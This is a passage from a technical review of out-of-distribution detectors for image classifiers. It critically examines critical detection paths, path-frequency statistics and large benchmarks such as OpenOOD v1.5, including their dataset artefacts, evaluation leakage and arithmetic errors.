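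Critical detection paths had the highest AUROC in all 18 tests, with one tie. Effective-path similarity, the only detector in the table that checks which parts of the network produced the answer, had a lower AUROC than maximum softmax probability in 17 of them.

Most of the improvement over effective-path similarity comes from using activation values. Unlike on/off patterns and effective paths, critical paths record how strongly each neuron fired. On SVHN, replacing the similarity with SVDD on neurons from the same effective paths raised AUROC by 17.3 points, and switching to the searched paths added another 2.5. The average gains were 10.4 and 1.1 points.

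The tracing rule hardly seems to matter. Neuron path coverage and effective paths select neurons in different ways, but the detectors built on them differed by only 0.1 points on average. Neurons chosen at random might do almost as well. Zhao and colleagues come close to testing this by comparing the best random starting path with the best path after the search. The search clearly helped on OOD images and adversarial examples, though often not on random noise. But they compared single paths, so the result doesn't show how well a vote of 21 random paths would do.

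They also did not test whether the neurons need to come from different layers. The same search could choose 16 neurons from anywhere in VGG-16. If that did equally well, the success would come from selecting informative neurons, and the path structure would be unnecessary. On SVHN, the detector with SVDD on one early layer had an AUROC within 0.6 points of the critical paths', although its FPR95 was three points higher.

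### Fooling images

Fooling images are meaningless pictures that an algorithm evolves until a network labels them with high confidence. Effective-path similarity failed on them in all five networks.

| Network | Effective-path similarity, AUROC | Effective-path similarity, FPR95 | Critical detection paths, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 54.37% | 91.53% | 99.62% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 48.39% | 99.96% | 99.89% |
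| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 41.66% | 99.92% | 100.00% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 48.54% | 97.01% | 99.96% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 42.98% | 99.82% | 99.99% |

Zhao and colleagues say that an anomaly with a probability close to a normal image's also has the same effective path. That doesn't follow in general, since P and Q have the same probabilities but different effective paths. A more specific explanation is that the algorithm strengthens features the network already associates with the class. The image then resembles R, whose activations are far too strong but whose logit comes from the usual connection. SVDD can catch such an image because it uses activation sizes.

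These results contrast with the AUROC of 91% that Qiu and colleagues reported for unrecognisable images on AlexNet. One likely reason is that their detector also used the path from the second-ranked class and combined the layers with weights fitted to adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues describe comparing similarities and mention neither step.

The code may also differ, because Zhao and colleagues used DeepDataProfiler, a library from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They say the method selects neurons whose activations exceed a fixed threshold, whereas the 2019 algorithm ranks contributions. The poor results therefore apply to one simplified implementation, and the full 2019 detector might do better.

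The images also differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results. On LeNet, Qiu and colleagues' detector had flagged 93.85% of random images, whereas effective-path similarity caught 71.40% of Gaussian-noise images and only 11.15% of uniform-noise images.

### The images used to choose the paths

The search used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) as its anomalies for LeNet and TinyImageNet for the other networks. Five of the 18 reported tests use one of these datasets, which had already helped to choose the paths, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe setting aside separate images for them. The two other SVDD detectors make a fairer comparison than maximum softmax probability, because they also used some OOD images, to choose their early layer, while maximum softmax probability needs none.

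The normal images in the mixed set and those used to set the thresholds all came from the test set. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 adversarial examples per class to match the number of normal images, which suggests that the search used all 1,000 test images of each class. Each step of the search favors a path on which the most suspicious 5% of those particular images happen to look less unusual. This could make FPR95 look better than it would be on new images. Using normal images kept out of both training and testing would have avoided the problem.

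Zhao and colleagues partly address the concern about TinyImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 networks, they chose paths using adversarial examples instead of OOD images, then tested them on OOD images and noise. The results were about the same in most cases. Paths chosen on OOD images did slightly worse on adversarial examples, with a few large drops. The search therefore doesn't seem to need OOD images, though it still needs anomalies of some kind. The search in this experiment also still used test-set images.

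The choice of anomalies mattered more in adversarial detection. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 14.96% when the search used examples from all five attacks, but 69.14% when it used only FGSM. This result doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' claim that paths chosen on FGSM generalise well, though some of their other results do. Even with examples from every attack, critical detection paths had the highest AUROC in only 11 of 25 adversarial tests.

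The Mahalanobis baseline was also weak. In discussing adversarial examples, Zhao and colleagues explain that they used only the logit layer, rather than combining layers with fitted weights, and the low OOD scores suggest they did the same for OOD detection. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their baseline reached an AUROC of 82.19% on a ResNet, while Lee and colleagues reported 99.14% for the full detector on a different ResNet.

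The comparison omits the full Mahalanobis detector because tuning it requires anomalies. But the search for detection paths also needs them, so a fairer test would have fitted the Mahalanobis layer weights on the TinyImageNet images used in that search.

### Artefacts in resized images

CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink or crop larger photographs before using them as OOD images. Liang and colleagues produced widely used shrunken and cropped versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, and a shrunken version of iSUN, another collection of scenes.

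Both kinds of processing can leave traces unrelated to unfamiliar classes. *CSI* (2020) found artificial noise in the resized LSUN and ImageNet images, and showed that a simple measure of an image's smoothness could detect it. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reported that the cropped images have a black frame two pixels wide. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized LSUN with several methods and found that detection results varied strongly with the method. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of blending them, gave unusually low FPR95.

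Zhao and colleagues name the datasets but don't say which versions they used or how they resized the images. Their results are consistent with resizing artefacts making detection easier. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, FPR95 was below 2% for TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, but about 9% for SVHN, whose images are already the right size. A path includes neurons from the texture-sensitive early layers, so it could easily respond to resizing noise. The search on TinyImageNet might even select neurons that do.

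Artefacts can't explain the whole lead. Four of the tests pair CIFAR-10 with SVHN, in either direction, so neither collection needs resizing and the search never used the OOD dataset. On these tests, critical detection paths averaged an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 5.2%. The 2021 detector averaged 97.5% and 15.0%, and activations on neurons from effective paths averaged 97.4% and 14.6%. However, the normal images still came from the test set in all four, and house numbers look so unlike CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles that these tests provide little evidence about near-OOD images. TinyImageNet came closest to a near-OOD test, but it was also the dataset used for the search.

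### Running times

Zhao and colleagues say their method is faster to set up than effective paths because it doesn't trace every training image separately. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they report 9,681 seconds for 5,000 search steps and 5.72 seconds to extract one effective path. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so extracting all the paths would take 286,000 seconds. The paper, a preprint from May 2025, gives 28,600, which is too low by a factor of ten. The other totals for effective paths equal the time for one image multiplied by the number of images, which suggests that they are estimates rather than measurements. The paper also makes a smaller error in the total for critical paths on LeNet, which it gives as 5,514.33 seconds, although the two parts, 5,740.32 and 44.01 seconds, add up to 5,784.33.

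The 5,000 steps produce one path, but the detector uses 21 for each class. The paper doesn't make clear whether the reported time covers one class or all ten. The table gives the reported time multiplied by 21, on the more favourable assumption that the reported time covers all ten.

| Network | One search | 21 searches | Effective paths, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.6 hours | 33 hours | 5.7 hours |
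| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 hours | 56 hours | 79 hours |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.4 hours | 114 hours | 335 hours |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 7.4 hours | 156 hours | 118 hours |
| ResNet, SVHN | 8.5 hours | 179 hours | 241 hours |

On this reading, critical paths take less time than effective paths on three of the five networks. If the reported time covers only one class, the search takes ten times as long as the table shows and is slower on all five. Engineers could run the searches in parallel, but they could also extract effective paths in parallel. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the search may require too much computation for large networks with many classes. For ImageNet, it would have to find 21 paths for each of 1,000 classes, or 21,000 in total.

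The advantage is clearer at run time, because the network already computes the activations and the monitor only has to read them and evaluate 21 small models. Scoring all the adversarial test images for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 took 71 seconds, about as long as extracting the effective paths of 12 images.

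## Path statistics as a measure of a whole model

Contributions can also describe a whole model instead of a single image. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, record how often each connection in a layer matters for images of each class, then measure how much these frequencies differ between classes. They hypothesize that a robust network, one that keeps working when the appearance of its inputs changes, uses clearly different connections for different classes. They present the method as a diagnostic tool for models, not a replacement for OOD detectors.

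### From contributions to class frequencies

The method starts from the same contributions that effective paths and DICE use, arranged in a matrix N where N_ij is the amount input j adds to neuron i. For each image, a rule marks each contribution as significant or not. A connection's frequency in a class is the share of that class's images for which its contribution is significant.

Khaitan and Banerjee treat each connection as a biased coin (a Bernoulli distribution) whose probability is this frequency. They compare classes using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For a connection with frequency p in class A and q in class B, the divergence from A to B is

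p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The total is the sum over all connections. The table works this out for a layer with two connections.

| Connection | Frequency in A | Frequency in B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.146 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.116 |

The total is 1.262, and nearly all of it comes from the first connection. Swapping A and B gives a different total, 1.516, because the KL divergence isn't symmetric. If a change of style moved the first connection's frequencies to 0.6 and 0.4, and both of the second's to 0.2, the divergence from A to B would fall to 0.081.

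They also calculate each class's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its connections are. A connection that is always or never significant has an entropy of zero, and one that is significant for half of the images has the maximum, 0.693. They expect a robust network to have large divergences between classes and low entropy within each class.

The final layer of InceptionV3, a convolutional network, has about two million connections, yet all the divergences reported for it are below 1. The printed formula is a sum, but the reported values are therefore probably averages per connection.

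### A problem with the significance rule

The printed rule marks a contribution as significant if

|N_ij| > n · Σ_k N_ik

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. To compare a contribution with the average, the rule would have to divide the sum by n instead of multiplying it. In the small network, P's contributions to A are 4, 0 and 0, with an average of 1.33, so the connection from h1 would count as significant. Under the printed rule the threshold is 12, and no connection passes. The factor looks like a misprint for 1/n.

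Both versions also compare an absolute value with a sum that can be negative. If a neuron receives contributions of 1, −4 and 0, the sum is −3 and the threshold is negative in both versions. All three connections then count as significant, including the one that contributed nothing.

In a wide layer, n times the sum is usually far larger than any single contribution or far below zero, so the printed rule would mark almost none of a neuron's connections when its sum is positive and all of them when its sum is negative. In the final layer, the rule would mostly record which logits are negative, and it couldn't distinguish P from Q.

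One result suggests that the code may follow the printed rule. In an untrained ViT-B/32, exactly half of the connections were significant for every image, and the zero entropy means it was the same half each time. The printed rule would produce this if the same half of the logits were negative for every image. A comparison with the average would probably have marked nearly all the connections as significant, because positive and negative contributions almost cancel in an untrained layer, so the average is close to zero. Other rules could also give one half, so this is weak evidence, but it leaves some doubt about whether the results describe paths or the signs of logits.

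### Normal training and memorisation

A network can fit its training data without learning anything that applies to new images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the training labels with random ones. InceptionV3 still reached 95.20% accuracy on the ImageNet training images. A small AlexNet reached 99.82% on the CIFAR-10 training images but 9.86% on the test images, where random guessing gives 10%.

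Khaitan and Banerjee repeated both experiments, expecting a network that had memorised random labels to separate the classes no better than an untrained one. They also measured two networks trained only on normal labels, because training them on random labels would have taken too much computation. The table gives averages for the final layer. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

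| Network and training | Divergence, ImageNet | Divergence, ImageNet-R | Entropy, ImageNet | Entropy, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 0.0081 | 0.026 | 0.0426 | 0.0329 |
| InceptionV3, random labels | 0.0115 | 0.0058 | 0.0234 | 0.0260 |
| InceptionV3, normal labels | 0.3650 | 0.0635 | 0.2993 | 0.2646 |
| ResNet50, untrained | 0.0086 | 0.0031 | 0.0342 | 0.0277 |
| ResNet50, normal labels | 0.2271 | 0.0776 | 0.4582 | 0.5765 |
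| ViT-B/32, untrained | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| ViT-B/32, normal labels | 0.1211 | 0.0335 | 0.1552 | 0.1909 |

Normal training increased InceptionV3's divergence on ImageNet by a factor of 45, while training on random labels barely changed it. The small values may be little more than sampling noise. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so two classes with identical true frequencies would still show a divergence of about 0.02 on a connection that is significant for around half of the images. ImageNet-R averages 150 images per class, which should cut this noise to a third, and the untrained ResNet50's divergence did fall to about a third. The 0.026 for the untrained InceptionV3 doesn't fit this pattern and could be a misprint for 0.0026.

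The result for random labels follows almost directly from the test's design. The method groups images by their true class, and training on random labels doesn't push a network to process those classes differently. Accuracy on new images would reveal the same failure more simply. The experiment does show that the statistic depends on what a network has learned, and that fitting the training data isn't enough to raise it.

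The entropy results, however, contradict the hypothesis. Khaitan and Banerjee write that entropy fell with normal training, but in their figures it rises in all three networks, from 0.0426 to 0.2993 in InceptionV3. An untrained network can have very low entropy because it responds similarly to every image, so low entropy alone can't indicate robustness.

Greater separation isn't always better either. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos controlled how strongly individual neurons favoured particular classes. Making neurons more selective reduced test accuracy considerably, while making them less selective did little harm and sometimes helped. These results concern single neurons, so they don't rule out a benefit from separation across a whole layer.

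### Known classes in a new style

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-R from 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

The divergence between classes also fell on ImageNet-R, to 17% of its ImageNet value for InceptionV3, 34% for ResNet50 and 28% for ViT-B/32. The hypothesis predicts this drop, since a network that confuses classes more often probably also uses more similar connections for them. Entropy again gave mixed results, rising for ResNet50 and ViT-B/32 but falling for InceptionV3.

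Three networks are too few to show that the divergence measures robustness. InceptionV3 had the largest divergence on ImageNet but lost the largest share of it on ImageNet-R, so a high value on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that the separation will persist when the style changes. A stronger test would compare the divergence with accuracy across many networks and kinds of shift.

Khaitan and Banerjee also compared each ImageNet-R class with ImageNet classes. The divergence between renditions and photographs of the same class was much smaller than the divergence between photographs of different classes. They take this to mean that the network often uses much the same connections for OOD images as for ordinary ones. But ImageNet-R tests covariate shift, and a robust classifier should treat a drawing of a penguin much like a photograph of one. The result does not show how the connections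 would differ for an animal the network never learned.

The share of significant connections changed as well. For the two InceptionV3 classes that Khaitan and Banerjee plotted, king penguins and cheeseburgers, normal training made significant connections rarer, while training on random labels made them more common. The normally trained network had more of them on ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs. Khaitan and Banerjee attribute this increase to badly matched batch-normalization statistics. They present this as an established cause and cite ReAct, where Sun and colleagues had proposed it only tentatively.

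### Small differences between CIFAR-10 and house numbers

The CIFAR-10 experiments used the small AlexNet, whose last two layers are both fully connected, so the method could cover both. One test set was CIFAR-10.1, a replacement for the CIFAR-10 test set introduced in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018). Its creators aimed to match the original data as closely as possible, yet the accuracy of a broad range of networks dropped by 4% to 10% on it.

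The table gives the mean divergence between classes for the AlexNet trained on normal labels. When the network was untrained or trained on random labels, the divergence stayed between 0.011 and 0.021 on every dataset and layer.

| Images | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2822 | 0.1228 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.1933 | 0.0865 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.1164 | 0.0610 |

The divergence was nearly a third lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10 in both layers, though Khaitan and Banerjee call the two sets of results extremely similar. The divergence may be more sensitive to small shifts than accuracy is.

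The TinyImageNet result mixes two kinds of shift. The researchers assigned some TinyImageNet classes to seven of CIFAR-10's ten, but the matches are loose, with gazelles counted as deer, red pandas as cats and bullet trains as trucks. The lower divergence could come from the different photographs or from these unfamiliar objects.

Khaitan and Banerjee also measured how far each dataset's classes lay from CIFAR-10's. SVHN and TinyImageNet were only slightly further away than CIFAR-10.1, even though SVHN contains house numbers and CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles. They conclude that the statistics are better suited to diagnosing shifts in a model's representations than to detecting OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues' last-layer Mahalanobis detector had separated the same two datasets from CIFAR-10 well, but it used a ResNet, so part of the difference in results may come from the network.

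The AlexNet results also complicate the link between robustness and having few significant connections. In the last layer, normal training made significant connections more common instead of rarer. In the second-to-last layer, they were rarest after training on random labels, most common before training, and in between after training on normal labels. Khaitan and Banerjee suggest that a moderate number is best, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

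### Three other measures of separation

To check whether significant connections are needed, Khaitan and Banerjee measured the separation between classes in three other ways. The table shows class separation for InceptionV3 on ImageNet, with each row on its own scale.

| Measure | Untrained | Random labels | Normal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of significant connections | 0.0081 | 0.0115 | 0.3650 |
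| Average contributions | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Softmax of the final layer | 0.0595 | 0.0342 | 0.0725 |
| Average distance between activations | 13.61 | 29.63 | 15.71 |

Only the significant-connections measure increased substantially with normal training on all three architectures. Softmax separation fell on ViT-B/32, for instance, and the distance between activations fell on ResNet50 and ViT-B/32. The paper concludes that significant connections are a more meaningful diagnostic than the alternatives, but it didn't test the alternatives fairly.

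A softmax first turned the average contributions into probabilities. The reported spread within classes is 7.6251 for every version of InceptionV3 and ResNet50. That is almost exactly the natural logarithm of 2,048, the entropy of a uniform distribution over the layer's 2,048 inputs. The softmax had therefore removed nearly all the differences before the comparison.

The values for the final softmax are implausibly small. If a network gives one image an 80% probability of being a cat and another an 80% probability of being a car, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes, the divergence between the two outputs is about 6.6. The reported average between classes for the trained InceptionV3 is 0.0725, slightly less than the 0.0743 within classes. An accurate classifier should separate its classes far more than this. The values may be this small because the calculation applied the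 softmax to the features entering the final layer instead of the logits.

The last measure also differs from the usual energy distance, which is unrelated to the energy score. The usual energy distance doubles the average distance between two classes and subtracts the average distance within each. The last measure omits the subtraction, so it depends heavily on the overall size of the activations. Applying the subtraction to the published averages gives values that rise with normal training from 0.78 to 0.85 for ResNet50 and from 5.44 to 12.39 for ViT-B/32, but fall from 0.46 to 0.37 for InceptionV3.

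There is also reason to doubt that activations lack the relevant information, because a trained layer's weights are the same for every image, so its contributions can differ between images only if the activations do. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, worked with features directly and found that separation between classes correlated strongly with accuracy under shift. How tightly each class clustered did not reflect accuracy, which parallels the contradictory entropy results. Their score is also designed to estimate accuracy without labels, whereas the path statistics need the class of every image, and anyone with those labels can measure the network's accuracy directly.

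### From class frequencies to a single image

Khaitan and Banerjee don't score individual images, so they give no AUROC. Good separation between classes doesn't imply that a detector based on the same connections would work, because frequencies don't record which connections occur together. Suppose half of the images in class A use only the first of two connections and the other half use only the second, while half of the OOD images use both and the other half use neither. Each connection then has a frequency of 0.5 in both groups, so the divergence is zero, even though no OOD image has a pattern that occurs in class A.

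One could still build a detector from the frequencies by checking how probable an image's pattern of significant connections is for its predicted class. In the small network, if significance is judged by comparing each contribution with the average, the connection from h1 to A is significant for about 99.9% of A images and the one from h3 to A for about 10%. For Q, the h3 connection is significant and the h1 connection is not. Treating the connections as independent and adding the negative logarithms of the probabilities of each connection's observed state gives Q a suspicion score of about 9, compared with 0.1 for P, R and S. Q would still look suspicious if a few training images had used h3, whereas one such image can be enough for Q to pass a class-path check. R and S would still pass, for the same reason as with effective paths.

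*Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) had already used contributions to score single images. For each layer, the method connects all the neurons in a tree that keeps the largest possible contributions, ignoring sign, and sorts the values along the tree. The score is the distance between these sorted values and the average for the predicted class, averaged over the layers. Like HAct's histograms, the sorted values can't distinguish P from Q in the small network's final layer.

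On a network trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 65.8% against SVHN and 57.3% against Textures. The baseline, maximum softmax probability, reached only 27.6% and 32.6%, far below its usual results.

The same score was more useful for choosing between models. Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to distinguish two of MNIST's ten digits, and ranked them by their average score on the same unlabelled images of two digits. The five networks with the lowest scores were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. When they ranked the networks by softmax confidence instead, the difference was 6.6 points.

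## What large benchmarks show about activation-based detectors

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a detector, each with its own choice of networks, OOD sets and settings. Benchmarks that test many detectors under the same conditions remove several advantages a new method can have in its own paper.

### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers should test every detector on the same trained networks, because changing the network can affect the results more than changing the detector. They should choose the settings without using the OOD images from the final test. The test should include both near-OOD and far-OOD sets, since a detector can fail on one of them and still have a good average.

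The OOD sets also have to be free of known classes. Suppose 10% of the images in an OOD set show known classes and look like ordinary ID images. A detector that responds only to unfamiliar classes can't distinguish these images from ID images, so it ranks them correctly against ID images only half the time, and the best possible AUROC falls from 100% to 95%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones, so its FPR95 can't fall below 9.5%. A detector with a lower FPR95 must be responding to something besides the class, such as how the images were resized.

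This kind of contamination is common. *OpenOOD v1.5* removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. The removed TinyImageNet images would make up 12% of TinyImageNet's 10,000-image validation set. Critical detection paths had an FPR95 below 2% on TinyImageNet with both CIFAR-10 networks. If Zhao and colleagues' test images included a similar share of known classes, their detector must have been responding to something besides unfamiliar classes.

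### OpenOOD v1.5

A review of more than 100 recent papers, done for the benchmark, found no consistent choice of datasets. Some researchers had also trained or tuned their methods on the out-of-distribution images used for testing. The benchmark covers 40 methods, about half of them post-hoc. Its four standard tests use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as training sets.

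The benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, and their classes don't appear in the test sets. Detectors are tuned on 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes for the CIFAR tests, and on 1,763 OpenImage-O images for the ImageNet tests. Other images from the same two collections serve as test data, so tuning on images of a similar style may still improve a detector's results on one test set. The benchmark excludes the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because of their artefacts.

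The CIFAR benchmarks divide out-of-distribution sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by image content. The ImageNet benchmark divides them by how well existing detectors performed on them, so near-OOD images are harder to detect there partly because of how the groups were defined.

The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
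|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy score | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 84.20% | 89.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.43% | 73.90% | 49.67% | 67.52% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 92.20% | 76.99% | 86.38% |
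| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| Gram matrices | 58.66% | 71.73% | 61.70% | 79.71% |

ASH had the highest AUROC of any post-hoc method on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it was more than 12 points worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP). On near-OOD images, nearest neighbours did best for CIFAR-10 but trailed MSP by five points for ImageNet. Of the detectors in the table, only the relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP in every column, always by less than two points.

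The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's 73.90% in the table is an average over four far-OOD sets, including SVHN. In Lee and colleagues' own test, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.14%. The networks differ and only the benchmark figure is an average, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the original result came from fitting the layer weights on SVHN images.

On ImageNet, ASH scored 10.5 points higher than the softmax on far-OOD images but only 2.2 points higher on near-OOD ones. Papers introducing later detectors, such as SCALE and ActSub, report better near-OOD results. Researchers can submit such methods to OpenOOD's online leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which has separate rankings for the four standard tests and two full-spectrum ones.

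Changing how a classifier is trained can help as much as using a new detector. AugMix, which blends each training image with distorted copies of itself, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16%. The softmax detector improved less, from 76.02% to 77.49%. PixMix, another way of mixing images, lowered ASH's far-OOD AUROC from 95.74% to 92.17%.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

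*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl et al., January 2026) examines this interaction between training and detector by running 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes, none designed for OOD detection. Some recipes distort or mix the training images, some train on adversarial examples, and others use contrastive learning or longer schedules with stronger regularization.

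The eight OOD sets fall into four groups. The near-OOD and far-OOD sets are the same as in OpenOOD v1.5. The "extreme" group contains handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" group contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

Above the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, a classifier's accuracy seems almost unrelated to how well OOD detectors work, though researchers have often assumed that more accurate classifiers make detection easier. Among networks up to that level, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Above it, the correlation was −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but the fall is very slight. The rise is hard to interpret because most of the less accurate networks had trained on adversarial examples, which affects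 their logits as well as their accuracy.

ReAct and SCALE performed much worse on the most accurate networks, while GRAM, the Gram-matrix detector, hardly changed. Recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train the network on combinations of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits. ID and OOD images then overlap more, so a detector that relies on the size of activations is less able to tell them apart.

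Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explains. The group of OOD images accounted for 34%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21%, more than either did alone, and its share rose to 33% when they excluded the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors perform poorly. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

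SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, followed by GRAM at 6.54. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. SCALE, ASH, ReAct and DICE got their best or nearly best results on the standard network, the kind researchers usually use to develop such methods. GRAM's average was only 1.74 points below its result on that network. For networks trained with strong regularization, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM.

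GRAM's high rank is hard to reconcile with its poor results in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The extreme and synthetic images probably raise its rank, since they differ from photographs in simple visual statistics, but they can't explain the whole gap. Averaging perfect scores on those two groups with GRAM's OpenOOD results of 61.70% and 79.71% gives 85.4%, whereas Krumpl and colleagues report about 89.7%. The two studies probably used different implementations or settings, so the recommendation of GRAM needs an independent check.

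### Other architectures and degrees of shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also varied the architecture and the training set. Their study, which first appeared in November 2025, compares 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13 in three ways and used five random seeds for each combination of architecture and training method.

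The study grouped the OOD sets as near, middle or far by their measured distance from the training set, rather than dividing them into near and far by hand. It measured this distance using CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. The groups therefore depend on the training set. SVHN, for instance, is in the middle group for CIFAR but in the far group for TinyImageNet.

The table lists the scores that were most often statistically tied with the best score in a group.

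| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy score, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | Energy score, CTM, fDBD | Kernel PCA |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, residual score, pNML |

CTM compares an image's features with the class means, fDBD measures the features' distance from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines the network's outputs with nearest neighbours. Kernel PCA and the residual score measure how much of the feature vector the main patterns in the training features don't account for. ViM adds such a residual to the logits, and pNML is another score based on the network's outputs.

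The energy score therefore performs better here than in the ImageNet comparisons, at least on a convolutional network. One reason may be that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. The usual test also includes misclassified ID images, and rating one of these as likely OOD lowers a logit-based score's measured performance.

Mahalanobis++, a distance method that normalises the features, beat the original Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but was rarely among the winners. On ImageNet networks, it was the best score most often, in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the original. Normalising seems to matter most when there are many classes.

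The far-OOD results are less reliable because the OOD sets include the cropped and resized versions of LSUN. Some of the scores that did well on large shifts may have been detecting the black frames and resizing noise in those images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's method for choosing a detector in advance is also less powerful than its headline figures suggest. For each new network, it recommends a shortlist of about eight of the 22 scores. They judged each shortlist by its best member, but an operator would still have to pick one score from it. For near-OOD images on ResNet-18, the shortlists fell short of the best available score by an average of 0.93, compared with 2.08 for the strongest single score. But random shortlists of the same size fell short by only 1.46, so over half of the improvement came from counting only the best of several scores. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned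 transformers, the recommended shortlists did about as well as random ones.

### Whether the features contain the answer

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the problem, because training doesn't require a classifier to learn the differences that OOD detection needs. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

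A linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested on new images from the same sets, gives an estimate of how much information the features contain for telling the two apart. An ordinary detector never sees such labels, so this classifier should have a large advantage. On ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%, even with the features of a very large network pre-trained on images from the internet.

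The experiment doesn't prove Li and colleagues' claim that this remaining error is irreducible. A distance-based detector can draw a curved boundary through the features, whereas the linear classifier they used is limited to a flat one. Earlier layers may also contain differences that the penultimate features have lost, as multi-layer detectors' better results on textures suggest.

Features that are irrelevant to the particular OOD images were a second source of error. Using the OOD images to choose the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. An operator who doesn't know which OOD images will arrive can't make this choice in advance, which helps explain why a different detector does best on each benchmark.

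Their objection to density models applies to distances too. Suppose ID inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the ID data, −3 is more suspicious than 2 because it is further from 0. Yet −3 is much more likely to have come from the ID curve than from the OOD curve. Ranking inputs by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking them by value, with higher numbers more suspicious, gives 92.1%.

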